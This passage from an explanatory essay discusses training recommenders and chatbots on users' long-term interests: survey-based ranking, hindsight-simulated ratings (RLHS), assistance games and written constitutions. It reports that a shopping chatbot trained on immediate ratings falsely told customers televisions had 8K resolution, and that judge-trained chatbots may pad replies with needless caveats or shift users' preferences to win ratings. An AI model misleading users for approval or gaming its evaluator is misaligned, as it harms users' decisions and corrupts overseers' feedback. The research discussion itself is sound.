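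Even so, the new ranking seems to have helped users somewhat. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by only about 0.03%, but "not interested" reports fell by about 2.6% and other negative feedback by 1.5%. On another platform, *USM* (2024) found that a survey-based model reduced reports by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%.

Companies may still judge such systems mainly by engagement. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), which tests a correction for bias in satisfaction data, counts watch time and time spent in the app among its measures of user satisfaction. It is also harder to get people to answer more searching questions. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports that very few readers of an academic news service completed its short weekly surveys. People who do answer can be wrong about what they want, as in the study of AI help with emails.

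### Rating advice after its consequences

People questioned straight after a video or a conversation can't report what happens later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to solve this for chatbots with "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation". After a simulated user acts on a chatbot's advice, a language model simulates the result, and the rater sees that result before scoring the conversation.

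Ordinary ratings depend on what the rater expects to happen, which the chatbot can influence by making its advice sound good. The chatbot can improve a simulated result only by changing what the user decides to do, because the simulation doesn't use the chatbot's description of the product. An inaccurate simulation might still teach the chatbot to give bad advice, but it would not reward the chatbot for raising false hopes.

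Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly on a shopping assistant. A customer needs some feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has to ask the chatbot which of three products has it. Buying nothing is worth 0 to the customer, and buying a product without the feature is worth −1. Buying one with the feature is worth the lowest price among the products that have it, divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays €1,000 when €800 would have sufficed gets 0.8.

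Another language model played the customers and raters during training. As a chatbot trained on immediate ratings improved its scores, the true benefit to customers fell. In one case it claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. A chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that none of them was suitable.

The researchers then let 200 real people shop with one chatbot or the other. Participants rated the conversation before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could return the item.

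| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

Approval is a poor guide here because people liked both chatbots equally well until they found out what they had bought (first row).

The experiment is good evidence that delayed ratings can remove a reward for misleading people. But the experimenters told participants what to want, and a single fact determined whether they got it. Career advice may take years to prove right or wrong, and a simulation of those years would depend on guesses about the person. Delayed ratings also reflect only what people find out. Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so they would not have known if the chatbot had talked them out of buying a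 suitable television.

A later rating is still a form of approval. Carroll and colleagues' objection to judging people's lives by their final preferences applies here, because a chatbot could score well by changing what people care about before they give the rating.

### Machines that stay uncertain

The methods so far give the machine a better score to pursue. In an assistance game, the machine instead treats the score as something it doesn't know. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines this as a game between a person and a robot who both receive the same reward,

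R(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ)

where *s* is the state of the world, *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ stands for what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these as it watches the person act. It therefore has a reason to learn, and the person has a reason to teach it. A man who knows that his pantry is watching might make a point of putting a half-eaten bag away.

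*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows mathematically that what a robot can learn from an action depends on what the person would have done if he had wanted something else. A wrong model of people's errors can therefore make the robot misjudge what they want. Suppose a pantry's model starts with equal probabilities that its owner enjoys finishing bags and that he wants to eat less. The model assumes that a man who enjoys finishing bags does so 90% of the time, and that one who wants to eat less does so 10% of the time. Each finished bag then multiplies the odds that he enjoys it by 9, so after three bags the odds are 729 to 1.

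If a man who wants to eat less would also finish 90% of the bags he opens, those three bags are no evidence either way, and the odds should still be even. The pantry started with even odds, but its assumption about how people make mistakes has made it overconfident, and more data will only increase that overconfidence.

The error also removes the pantry's reason to ask the owner what he wants. Suppose buying the right size of bag is worth 1, buying the wrong size is worth −1, and asking reveals the right size but annoys the owner, which subtracts 0.1. At even odds, guessing is worth 0 on average and asking is worth 0.9, so the pantry should ask. At odds of 729 to 1 in favour of large bags, ordering them without asking has an expected value of about 0.997, so the pantry doesn't ask. If the owner wants to eat less, it will order the wrong size every time.

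A better pantry would also account for uncertainty about how often people lapse, so it would rely less on watching him and more on asking. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that it would still have to assume something about how he plans and what his answers mean. Assistance games give a machine an incentive to correct its mistakes, but whether it can detect a mistake depends on which kinds its designers anticipated.

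### Writing the aim down

Developers can also write down what they want a chatbot to do for its users. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model chooses the answers that better follow written principles, and its choices help train the preference model. The preference model's score then reflects those choices rather than whether a user liked the answer.

Some of these documents mention users' interests explicitly. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks the model to weigh users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. It treats people's reliance on Claude as acceptable if they would endorse it on reflection, so Claude can give someone the code they ask for without teaching them how to write it. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, tells its models not to be sycophantic.

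Anybody can read a written principle and object to it, whereas the assumptions behind a click-based score are easy to overlook. Using a written principle also draws on what language models have learned from text about what is good for people. A model acting as judge can easily rate a reply recommending a doctor as better for the man with the mole than one that reassures him, but it can't determine from the principle whether he would rather hear this before or after his daughter's wedding.

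A chatbot trained in this way also learns to satisfy the judge, which may not be the same as helping the user. If the judge treats "please see a professional" as a sign of concern, the chatbot may add it to every reply. The preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested, for instance, did little to reduce risky replies. But the result doesn't settle how well a rule about users' long-term good would work, because Anthropic had trained the model on broader aims.

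### Who decides what was a mistake?

Training a system on interests instead of behaviour requires somebody to decide that some choices were mistakes. Overriding people's choices for their own good is paternalism, and critics may reasonably ask what entitles a technology company to do it.

The objection has little force against some corrections, because a user who never looked at the tenth search result did not choose to avoid it. It has more force when the user did make a choice. Engineers already try to make recommendations as varied as a user's past choices, but Kleinberg and colleagues argue that people try too few new things. To correct for this, a recommender would have to show users things that, judging by their behaviour, they don't want. Many users might be grateful, but those who really love the same five websites would get a worse feed.

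Learning from surveys of similar people creates the same problem. Suppose 80% of 50-year-old pantry owners regret their crisps, and the company cuts crisp orders for everyone that age. The contented crisp-eater, who is 50, goes without because other people regret theirs.

Taking clicks at face value is also a choice. A platform has to put some post first, and if it ranks by clicks, it favours a user's impulses over his considered wishes. The company has money at stake whether it ranks by clicks or by an estimate of users' interests. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that designers define "value" when they pick an anchor, and Bakhshi and colleagues did much the same when they picked a survey question that predicts return visits. A company could call whatever keeps people coming back their true interest.

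Giving information is easier to justify than restricting choices. A chatbot that tells the man his mole needs checking corrects a false belief and leaves the decision to him. It could also ask whether he wants to hear about risks now, instead of guessing about the wedding.

For systems that fill feeds or pantries, the best approach is to let users say which of their choices they regard as mistakes. Facebook lets people ask to see more or less of a kind of post, and Meta reports that some users like a post and then ask to see less of that kind. A platform that follows the request rather than the like overrides the user's behaviour because the user asked it to.

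Such instructions have to keep working when the user's mood changes. Suppose the pantry's owner sets a limit of two small bags a week, then demands a large one on Friday night. Always obeying his latest request would make the limit useless, but never letting him change it would take away his control over his own kitchen. He could decide in advance that any change will take effect the next morning. The pantry could then follow both requests without having to determine which one expresses his real wishes.

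Many people will never change such a setting, just as few answer surveys, so the developer still has to choose a default. It could start from what most users choose when asked, tell people what it has assumed about them, and let them change it easily. It would also have to avoid rewarding the system when users loosen their limits. Otherwise training could reinforce behaviour that persuades them to loosen those limits, which is the problem Ashton and Franklin raised about preferences over one's own preferences.
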